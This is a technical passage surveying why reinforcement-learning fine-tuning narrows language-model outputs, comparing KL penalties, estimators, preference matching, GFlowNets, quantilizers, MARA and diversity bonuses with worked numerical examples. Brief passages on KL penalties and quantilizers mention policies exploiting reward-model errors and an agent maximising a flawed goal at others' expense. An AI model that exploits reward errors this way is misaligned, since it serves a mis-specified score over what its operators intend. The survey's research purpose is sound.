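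When two answers earn the same reward, exact gradient ascent increases the likelier one's probability relative to the other's if that reward is above average, and decreases it if the reward is below average. Probability therefore becomes more concentrated among equally rewarded correct answers and more even among equally rewarded wrong ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. We can follow the exact gradient because the sum of the three scores z stays constant, and so does exp(−z) for geometry minus exp(−z) for algebra. The next table shows the probabilities as accuracy rises.

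| Accuracy | Algebra | Geometry | Odds of algebra over geometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.623 | 0.277 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.927 | 0.072 | 12.8 to 1 |

Both methods are more common at 90% accuracy than at the start. After that, geometry loses probability although it is always correct. The odds of algebra over geometry keep growing as the failure rate falls, so the policy slowly approaches always using algebra, even though a mixture would earn just as much reward. If both methods started with equal probabilities, they would stay equal, but any small difference would grow.

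At each step, an ideal KL-limited update maximises the reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. Huang and colleagues prove that this multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the odds between algebra and geometry would stay at 1.5 to 1 all the way to perfect accuracy. The two algorithms use the same reward and start from the same model, so in this example the optimiser alone causes the loss of variety.

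The calculation assumes that the model can adjust each response's score separately. In a language model, two solutions may share many tokens and all responses share the same weights, so the odds may differ from those in the table.

### Drift from sampling noise

Once a policy is always correct, every answer earns the average reward and the exact gradient is zero. But each update is estimated from the answers the model samples. If the algorithm rewards each correct sample with 1 and doesn't subtract the average, every update makes the sampled answers more likely. These changes cancel on average, but they still tend to reduce diversity.

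Suppose a model gives two correct answers equal probability and is trained on one sample at a time, with a deliberately large step of η = 1. The first update raises the sampled answer's probability to 0.731 and lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.582 nats. The second update can restore some diversity, raising entropy to 0.667 nats if the model samples the other answer. But the model is more likely to sample the same answer again, which lowers entropy to 0.467 nats, so the average after two updates is 0.521 nats.

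Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a general result of this kind. They study a model that finds paths through a network by choosing one point at a time. They assume that each choice depends only on the current point and the destination, that there is no KL penalty, and that the model has stopped making wrong choices. They measure diversity using the KL divergence from an even split over the correct choices to the policy. On average, an update never reduces this divergence, so diversity tends to fall even after accuracy reaches 100%.

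A one-layer transformer trained without a KL penalty on a network of 100 points reached 100% training accuracy, but it eventually gave only one distinct path in 100 attempts for each pair of points. Continued training also lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Adding a KL penalty preserved more paths but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

Huang and colleagues analyse repeated self-distillation, in which a model samples responses, trains on them as if they were all correct, and then repeats the process with the updated model. They prove that sampling noise lowers expected entropy at each step if different samples lead to different updates and entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along every possible update. A concave function curves downwards, so its average over scattered points is lower than its value at their centre.

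The concavity condition is a substantial restriction. In the two-answer example, entropy is concave only while the likelier answer has probability below about 0.82. Above that, a small noisy step raises entropy on average. Wang and colleagues' result does not have this limitation because their measure of diversity curves the same way everywhere.

Entropy still falls on average when the reward is negative. Huang and colleagues gave every sample a reward of −1, so each update made the sampled response less likely. Most updates raise entropy, but occasional large falls outweigh them. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A step of η = 1 raises entropy from 0.582 to 0.667 nats if the model samples the common answer, and lowers it to 0.275 if it samples the rare one. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.562, which is lower than the initial 0.582.

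The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning in general, where rewards differ and the average update isn't zero. Huang and colleagues argue that the same noise also contributes to collapse there. In one of their experiments, standard methods for reducing noise, such as subtracting an average reward, consistently slowed the fall in entropy. When all the responses in a group are correct, subtracting the group's average gives each an advantage of zero, so that group causes no drift. Groups with both correct and wrong answers still produce noise.

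### KL penalties that do something else

Even a run with a KL penalty in its code may not optimise the penalised objective. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. If ρ is the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its current probability, they are

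K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the current policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5 each. K1 is 0.588 for the first token and −1.609 for the second, while K3 is 0.143 and 2.391. Averaged over the policy's samples, both give the correct divergence of 0.368 nats. But training also uses a gradient, which can be wrong even when the value is correct.

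The result depends on whether the program subtracts the KL estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Subtracting it from the reward makes it part of the score for a sampled response. If the program adds it to the loss, automatic differentiation applies to the estimate directly and ignores how the policy affects which responses it samples.

| Estimator and position | Effect of its average gradient | Training in the experiments |
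| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse-KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, only added noise | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A forward-KL penalty at each token | Stable |

GRPO made the last arrangement popular. A developer who uses it may believe the run has a reverse-KL penalty when the penalty is closer to forward KL, which has a different optimum.

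Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on science tests. The tests didn't measure which arrangement preserves more varied answers. But the results do mean that two runs with the same stated β may not be comparable, and a run with K1 in the loss is no evidence about what a KL penalty does.

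### Recipes with and without the penalty

In RLHF, the KL penalty helps keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kirk and colleagues chose β = 0.05 partly to balance performance against the risk of the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. This reason for a penalty is weaker when a checker supplies the reward, because there are usually fewer errors to exploit. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models, as an approach that removes the penalty to encourage exploration.

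The KL penalty is supposed to preserve variety, but it also holds back responses that were rare under the reference model, including correct ones. *Addressing Performance Saturation* lists DAPO among the methods that counter entropy collapse by changing how they clip updates, which limits how far each update can change the probabilities of sampled tokens.

Shah and colleagues give a different reason to keep the penalty, which is that it can stabilise asynchronous training. In this setup, some computers generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from slightly outdated versions. When they trained Qwen3-4B this way on a number puzzle, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with β = 0.005 stayed steady with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the gap in performance, so a fixed reference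 may not be the only solution.

Wang and colleagues suggest that whether a KL penalty helps depends on the starting model. If the model already gives reasonable probabilities to good answers, staying close to it preserves useful variety, but if it gives them very little probability, the penalty mainly hinders learning.

### Penalising changes only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes as well as its variety. It discourages changes to the total probability of correct answers, the mix of correct answers and the mix of wrong ones. Two 2026 proposals penalise only changes to the mix of correct answers.

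CoKL, the method in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, uses the forward KL divergence from the reference model's correct answers to the current model's. The optimal model always answers correctly and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. In the earlier example where geometry was the rare method, the odds of algebra to geometry would stay at 99 to 1.

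The paper also proves that ordinary KL penalties always leave some probability on wrong answers, though the amount varies greatly, and with a weak reverse-KL penalty the loss of accuracy is negligible in theory. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum is wrong 0.04% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the forward-KL optimum.

As β approaches zero, the ordinary reverse-KL optimum approaches the same mixture as CoKL, but in practice the two objectives differ in how strongly they resist drift. Suppose a policy loses one of two equally likely correct answers. An ordinary penalty with β = 0.001 lowers its score by only 0.001 × ln 2, or about 0.0007, so sampling noise can easily overcome it. This may help explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment, at least at the weaker penalties. A conditional penalty can be much stronger without opposing the move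 from wrong answers to correct ones.

Huang and colleagues' version, Conditional KL (CKL), uses the reverse direction. For each correct response in a group, it calculates how much the log-probability has risen since the reference model, then subtracts the average rise among the correct responses. If the log-probabilities of three correct responses have risen by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5 nats, the average is 1.5, so the method penalises the first two in proportion to 0.5 and gives the third a bonus in proportion to 1.0. If all three had risen equally, there would be no penalty. The method needs at least two correct responses in a group, so it provides no protection on problems that the model almost never solves.

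Huang and colleagues tested CKL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on mathematics problems with GRPO. With a coefficient of 1, CKL preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher. Some variety was still lost because updates for one response also affect others through the shared weights. Neither conditional method tries to correct an imbalance in the reference model, so geometry would remain rare.

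### Narrowing that begins with the data

The reference model may already have lost variety before reward training starts. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a supervised model rather than the base model, so their results leave out any variety lost during supervised fine-tuning. Mistral's poor results on random choices after instruction tuning, described earlier, show that this loss can be large even without RLHF.

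Supervised training fits the distribution of its examples, so the variety of those examples matters. Wang and colleagues prove that, at the supervised optimum, their path-finding model chooses each next step exactly as often as it occurs in the data. If the data contain only one continuation for a situation, the optimal model is deterministic there, even though no reward is involved. Kirk and colleagues used instruction-following models whose example answers all came from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Imitating one model could easily make their answers less varied than those of a base model trained on the web.

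But supervised training can also increase variety. *ENVS* trains agents to operate a computer's graphical interface by imitating successful sequences of actions found through search. The trained agent's choice of actions had higher entropy than the base model's, whereas an agent trained with ARPO, a reinforcement learning method, had lower entropy.

Human raters can narrow the outputs in another way, if they prefer text that sounds typical. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality q(y) plus a small bonus for likely text, α·ln π0(y). Substituting this into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

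π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β).

The reference probabilities now have an exponent above 1, which favours common responses even among those of equal quality. With α = β = 0.1, C's probability in the running example falls from 0.151 to 0.080, while that of the mediocre A rises from 0.025 to 0.045. If B and C had equal quality, the odds between them would rise from 2:1 to 4:1. With the same α but β = 0.01, they would be 2,048:1. A slight preference for typical text can therefore cause severe collapse when the KL penalty is weak, even with a perfect optimiser.

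In West and Potts's poetry experiment, preferences followed pleasantness rather than originality. This is consistent with a taste for typicality, but the experiment did not measure typicality directly, and pleasant poems are not necessarily typical. Raters' preferences also cannot explain why entropy falls when the reward comes from a checker, which scores an unusual correct solution the same as a familiar one.

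## Other objectives with a stochastic optimum

The tilted distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Several other objectives have stochastic optima, but they differ in how often the optimal model returns each response. They also differ in the purpose of varied responses, such as representing people's opinions or making several attempts at a problem.

### Matching people's preferences

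If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a policy that maximises reward always gives the first. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that on matters of opinion the model should give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time, which they call preference matching. In their example, a restaurant chain must choose whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and the right choice may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

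For more than two responses, the method uses the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule in which people choose each response with probability proportional to exp(r). In the running example, this gives probabilities of 0.228 for A, 0.340 for B, 0.307 for C and 0.125 for D. When the policy returns either B or C, it returns B 52.5% of the time, which is also the share of people who prefer B to C.

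With β = 1, the tilted distribution is obtained by multiplying these probabilities by the reference probabilities and rescaling. The rewards imply that 40% of people prefer A to B, but the reference policy returns A more often than B, so the KL-penalised policy favours A by 53% to 47%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model almost never gives one of two responses, the trained model almost never gives it either, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove this bias.

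The optimum can erase a minority preference for two reasons. The reference model may favour the majority, and a small β magnifies any majority. Even with a balanced reference model, a 60 to 40 split in preferences becomes about 58 to 1 in the optimum at β = 0.1.

To show that collapse happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses and compared their probabilities under Llama-2-7B. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that length may explain this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. A short recommendation of coffee can therefore be far more probable than a long one, so comparing the probabilities of individual responses is a poor way to measure how often the model expresses each opinion.

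### Deriving the entropy term

Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π(y)) that, when added to the reward, makes preference matching optimal. At an optimum, moving a little probability between responses cannot improve the objective, so this quantity must be the same for every response:

r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π).

A preference-matching policy has r(y) = ln π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R + π·R′ = −ln π plus a constant, and the solution is

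R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The average of C₂/π over the policy's samples is C₂ times the number of responses, whatever the policy. Neither constant therefore affects the optimum, which leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. A weight of 0.5 would square the odds between responses, so the odds would no longer match people's choices.

As we have seen, an entropy bonus over all possible text should produce mostly gibberish, and experiments support this. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B with this bonus, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of each token, so a perplexity of 2,344 is like choosing each token from 2,344 equally likely options. For Llama-2-7B, the difference was much smaller: 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF.

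The practical version uses the entropy term only for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. With a threshold of 0.1 in the running example, D gets the KL penalty, and its probability drops from 0.125 to 0.007. A, B and C keep the same proportions relative to each other, with probabilities of 0.258, 0.386 and 0.349.

This version brought the models' preferences closer to the reward model's, reducing the average KL divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching the reward model is the method's own goal, so these results do not show that the models represented people's opinions better.

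Preference matching can misrepresent how popular an opinion is, because it assigns probability to individual texts and an opinion that can be worded in more ways gets more of it. Suppose people like coffee and tea equally, and there are 100 ways to recommend coffee and 300 ways to recommend tea, all with the same reward. A policy proportional to exp(r) recommends tea 75% of the time. Preference matching is also a poor goal for questions with one correct answer. If the correct answer has a reward of 1 and a single wrong answer has a reward of 0, the same kind of policy gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference.

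### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) make each response's probability proportional to the reward itself. They build an object step by step and treat probability as a flow that divides among the possible next steps. The rewards in the running example add up to 2.5, so the optimal probabilities are 0.24, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.

One training loss for GFlowNets, called trajectory balance, is

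(ln Z + ln π(y) − ln r(y))²,

where Z is a learned number. The loss is zero for every response with a positive reward only if π(y) = r(y)/Z, which makes Z the sum of the rewards.

This rule needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which rewards learned from human comparisons don't have. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't affect the tilted distribution, but it changes the reward-proportional probabilities to 0.249, 0.267, 0.262 and 0.222, making the worthless D almost as common as B.

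*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* aims for the same distribution by dividing each sampled response's reward by its current probability. The expected value of r(y)/π(y) under the policy is the sum of all the rewards, so it is the same for every policy that gives each response some probability. The method therefore works only if the training program treats 1/π(y) as a fixed weight when computing the gradient. The update then increases Σ r(y)·ln π(y), which is highest when probability is proportional to reward. Adding a KL penalty moves the optimum towards the reference policy.

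### FlowRL and the tilted distribution

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply trajectory balance to language models that reason step by step. They describe their aim as sampling in proportion to reward, but their target is proportional to exp(r/β) times the reference probability, which is the tilted distribution. Their setting corresponds to β = 1/15 for rewards normalised within each group of responses.

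To stabilise training, FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the response's length, which weakens the effective penalty as described earlier. For responses of 500 tokens, the effective β is 0.00013, so when rewards differ, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the highest-reward responses. Correct responses of equal length still keep their odds relative to one another under the reference model. Any extra variety in FlowRL's outputs therefore probably comes from how the training preserves those odds, not from an optimum that spreads probability more widely.

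Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with PPO and GRPO on six mathematics tests. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, PPO 43.3% and GRPO 38.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%. GRPO did better than FlowRL on one of the six tests at both sizes, by 10 points for the smaller model. When GPT-4o-mini judged the variety of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

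The learned Z was supposed to turn the rewards into a distribution, but it may have contributed little. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with random numbers and got an average accuracy of 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned version. They also found that gradients exploded in 55 of the 421 steps in FlowRL's published training log. Their own method, which estimates Z from the group of responses that training already samples, reached a programming-contest rating of 2,048 with a 14-billion-parameter model, 144 points above FlowRL. They prove that, without length normalisation and clipping, the method's target is also the tilted distribution. These results suggest that their method is a better way to train towards that distribution, but they do not test sampling in direct proportion to reward.

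### Limiting how much more likely a response can become

A KL penalty limits the average change from the reference policy. A designer could instead limit the change for every response, by maximising expected reward subject to

π(y) ≤ π0(y)/q for every y.

Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy raises the probability of the highest-reward response to its limit, then does the same for the next highest-reward response, until the probabilities add up to 1. With q = 0.45, the limits are 0.667 for B and 0.333 for C, which add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the highest-reward responses that make up 45% of its probability.

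Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of rule, called a quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for causing a crash. The agent's goal leaves out something its operators care about, and a perfect maximiser may exploit the omission.

The limit protects against such mistakes even when nobody has identified them. No response is more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however harmful the responses are. If the faulty reward model from earlier gives D a score of 1.2, the quantilizer with q = 0.45 returns D 11% of the time, B 67% and C 22%. The KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 returns D 50% of the time. A large enough reward error can outweigh the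 KL penalty, even for a response that is rare under the reference policy. If D's score rose to 12, the KL-penalised policy would return D almost always, but the quantilizer would still return it 11% of the time.

When the reward is accurate, this protection lowers the reward achievable at a given divergence. The quantilizer earns 0.967 at a divergence of 0.799 nats, while the tilted distribution with β = 0.1 earns 0.975 at 0.758 nats. The tilted distribution makes B 2.7 times as likely as the reference does, which exceeds the quantilizer's limit of 2.2.

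The guarantee also depends on the reference policy being safe enough. If the reference produces a disastrous response once in a million samples, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could produce one once in a thousand. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method works best when some fairly common actions are substantially better than typical ones, and that otherwise it is usually better to imitate the reference. A quantilizer can also be deterministic. In the example, any q of 0.30 or less gives "always B". This is unlikely for long responses, because no single text has that much probability under the reference policy.

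### Choosing the distribution first

Designers can also state how often they want each kind of response and train a model to match that distribution. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) allows requirements on each text, such as containing no curse words, and on the outputs as a whole, such as half of all generated biographies being about women. The target is the distribution that meets every requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

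Suppose a designer excludes A and D and wants C to make up half of the outputs. The target is then an even split between B and C. Without a penalty, no fixed reward could make this split the only optimum. The split is a tilted distribution in which C's reference probability counts double. The method computes the tilt from the stated frequencies, so the designer does not have to find the right rewards.

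Training then minimises the forward KL divergence from this target to the model. This differs from the forward-KL penalty discussed earlier. Ideally, the training data would be sampled from the target, but such samples are hard to get, so the method samples from a model and gives more weight to texts that are more likely under the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that some simpler methods approximate the same idea by keeping only high-reward responses and training the model to imitate them. If we sample responses from the reference policy in the example and keep those with rewards of at least 0.9, two-thirds of the kept responses are B and one-third are C. A model that imitates them perfectly is therefore the same quantilizer as before.

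*Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a separate target distribution for each group of sampled responses. At temperature 0.1, a group containing A, B and C has target probabilities proportional to exp(r/0.1), which are 0.013, 0.721 and 0.265. The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but the training loss is a squared difference, which keeps gradients from exploding. The method adds this loss to GRPO's usual objective, so training also maximises reward.

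The paper claims that, with a strong enough matching term, the policy samples in proportion to exp(r/0.1) at this temperature. However, the method compares average log-probabilities per token. Matching the target's 2.7-to-1 odds of B over C would therefore require a difference of 1 nat per token. For 500-token responses, the odds between the complete texts would then be exp(500) to 1. The method also cannot protect a good response that never appears in a group.

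On difficult optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, this method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On visual versions of the problems, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. These results suggest the method searches better than GRPO, but solution quality does not directly measure variety.

### Giving good responses equal probability

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change the reward so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good responses, it selects the one with the highest reference probability, called the anchor, z. Each good response y then receives the reward

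r(z) + β·(ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The added term cancels the reference policy's preference for common responses.

With a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. C is half as likely as B under the reference, so its reward rises from 0.9 to 1.069. At the new optimum, B and C each have probability 0.492 and A has 0.015. The expected reward under the original scores is 0.945, compared with 0.975 for the ordinary optimum.

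The optimum depends heavily on the threshold. If it is 0.95, only B is good and the optimum is the same as without the method. If it is 0.6, A also counts as good, and A, B and C each get a probability of about one third. Errors in the reward could also become more harmful, because the method favours rare texts above the threshold, and a strange text that the reward model overrates is likely to be rare.

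On the 1-or-2 task described earlier, the method was about as accurate as ordinary training but split its answers more evenly between 1 and 2, with either direction of KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, using a learned reward. The next table shows the results. RLOO is an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

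| Training method | Reward used in training | Separate reward model | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

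MARA scored highest on the separate reward model and used more varied wording. Its semantic diversity (variation in meaning) was no higher than GRPO's or RLOO's and lower than the base model's. The number of distinct answers rose, but with standard errors of about 0.25, only the forward-KL version shows a fairly clear gain.

The method also found more high-reward drug molecules than REINVENT in all four comparisons, and GX-Chen and colleagues judged the gain statistically significant in two. In one task, it found 6,834 instead of 6,569. But a measure of larger structural differences fell from 67 to 59 in that comparison and hardly changed in the others. These results fit the objective, which gives equal probability to each text or molecule, even if many are minor variations on one idea.

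### Scoring several samples together

In the earlier case of hidden preferences, two independent draws did best when they matched the 60 to 40 split. The same mathematics applies when the model is uncertain which of two answers is correct. Suppose y₁ is right with probability 0.6 and y₂ with probability 0.4, and the model makes k independent attempts. If it gives y₁ with probability p, its chance of success is

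1 − 0.6·(1 − p)ᵏ − 0.4·pᵏ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives odds of y₁ over y₂ of 1.5^(1/(k − 1)).

| Attempts | Best probability for y₁ | Chance of success | Always giving y₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

With more than two attempts, the best policy splits more evenly than 60 to 40, because y₁ is already likely to appear and the remaining attempts are better used on y₂.

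Randomising no longer helps if the reward is known, because a policy can succeed every time by always giving the correct answer, y₁. Scoring samples together therefore makes the optimum stochastic only if something about the reward is hidden from the policy, or if the score increases with differences between samples.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* describes earlier work that trained models on pass@k directly. If a model solves a problem with probability s, pass@k rises with s at a rate of k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 16, this rate is 13.8 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and practically zero for one it solves 90% of the time. The objective therefore concentrates on hard problems, which could help prevent the loss of rare solutions described earlier. But once the model always solves a problem, pass@k is 1 whether it uses one method or many.

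### Rewarding differences between responses

A more direct approach is to give responses extra reward for being different from one another. Suppose a model draws two responses independently, and each receives its own reward plus a bonus, b, if they differ. The average score per response is

Σ π(y)·r(y) + b·(1 − Σ π(y)²).

In the running example, always returning B is still best if b is 0.05 or less. At b = 0.1, the best policy returns B 75% of the time and C 25%. At b = 1, the best policy returns A 22% of the time, because a mediocre response is worth returning if it is different enough. If only responses with rewards of at least 0.9 can earn the bonus, the best policy at b = 1 never returns A. It returns B 52.5% of the time and C 47.5%.

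*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses this kind of quality threshold in a method called MoDA. The model responds to each prompt in six roles, labelled only by number, such as "role 1" and "role 2". A separate model converts each answer into a vector, and the bonus depends on the distance to the nearest other answer's vector. An answer earns the bonus only if its quality score exceeds a threshold set from the original model's answers to the same prompt. Penalties discourage the model from appearing more diverse by writing overly long answers or switching languages.

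When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades. The original Qwen3-8B gave about 18, or about 16 when prompted with Misaki and Akiba's random-string method. The trained model's semantic diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, a version of DPO that favours responses that are both good and unusual. The trained model also scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the original on average across general tests, and the reward for quality may explain much of that gain.

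The role numbers also change the optimal policy. With a bonus of 0.1 in the running example, one role can always return B and the other C, for an average score of 1.05, while two independent draws can score at most about 1.01. The best policy is therefore deterministic within each role, and users get varied responses if the software assigns roles at random. Without a role number, the model behaves as usual, which suits requests for a single answer.

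*Forty Shades of Blue* describes DARLING, which multiplies a response's quality score by its difference score, so an excellent response with a difference score of zero gets zero reward. Another method, DQO, scores the diversity of a whole group of responses and gives each one the same bonus, which makes it harder to tell which responses contributed to the diversity.

### What each objective assumes

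The table compares the optimal probabilities in the running example and shows one change to the rewards that would not affect each optimum.

| Objective | A | B | C | D | Change with no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.823 | 0.151 | almost 0 | Adding a constant |
| Preference matching | 0.228 | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.125 | Adding a constant |
| Proportional to reward | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0 | Multiplying by a positive constant |
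| Quantilizer, q = 0.45 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | Any change that keeps the same order |
| MARA, threshold 0.9, β = 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.492 | 0.492 | almost 0 | Changing C's reward while it stays above the threshold |
| Difference bonus, b = 0.1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | Adding a constant |

Preference matching suits rewards learned from human comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry rule determines the differences between those rewards. A quantilizer needs only a ranking, so it works even if nobody knows how much better one response is than another. MARA needs a reward that reliably separates good responses from bad ones, but it can ignore small differences among the good ones. It is therefore a better choice than an ordinary KL penalty when those differences are mostly noise.

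The objectives also differ in what they need from the reference policy. A quantilizer relies on it to make disastrous responses rare. MARA relies on it much less, discarding its relative probabilities among good responses but keeping them among bad ones. The conditional KL penalties described earlier instead keep its relative probabilities among correct answers. Preference matching needs the reference policy only to exclude unnatural text, and a difference bonus does not need it at all, although MoDA also includes a KL penalty.

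The right objective depends on why someone wants variety. A pollster simulating public opinion needs the correct proportions, so an even split between B and C would be a mistake if people preferred B by 9 to 1. A chemist looking for drug candidates may want structurally different molecules however common each type is, and would need a good measure of structural difference. Someone attempting a mathematics problem several times needs variety only while the correct answer is uncertain.
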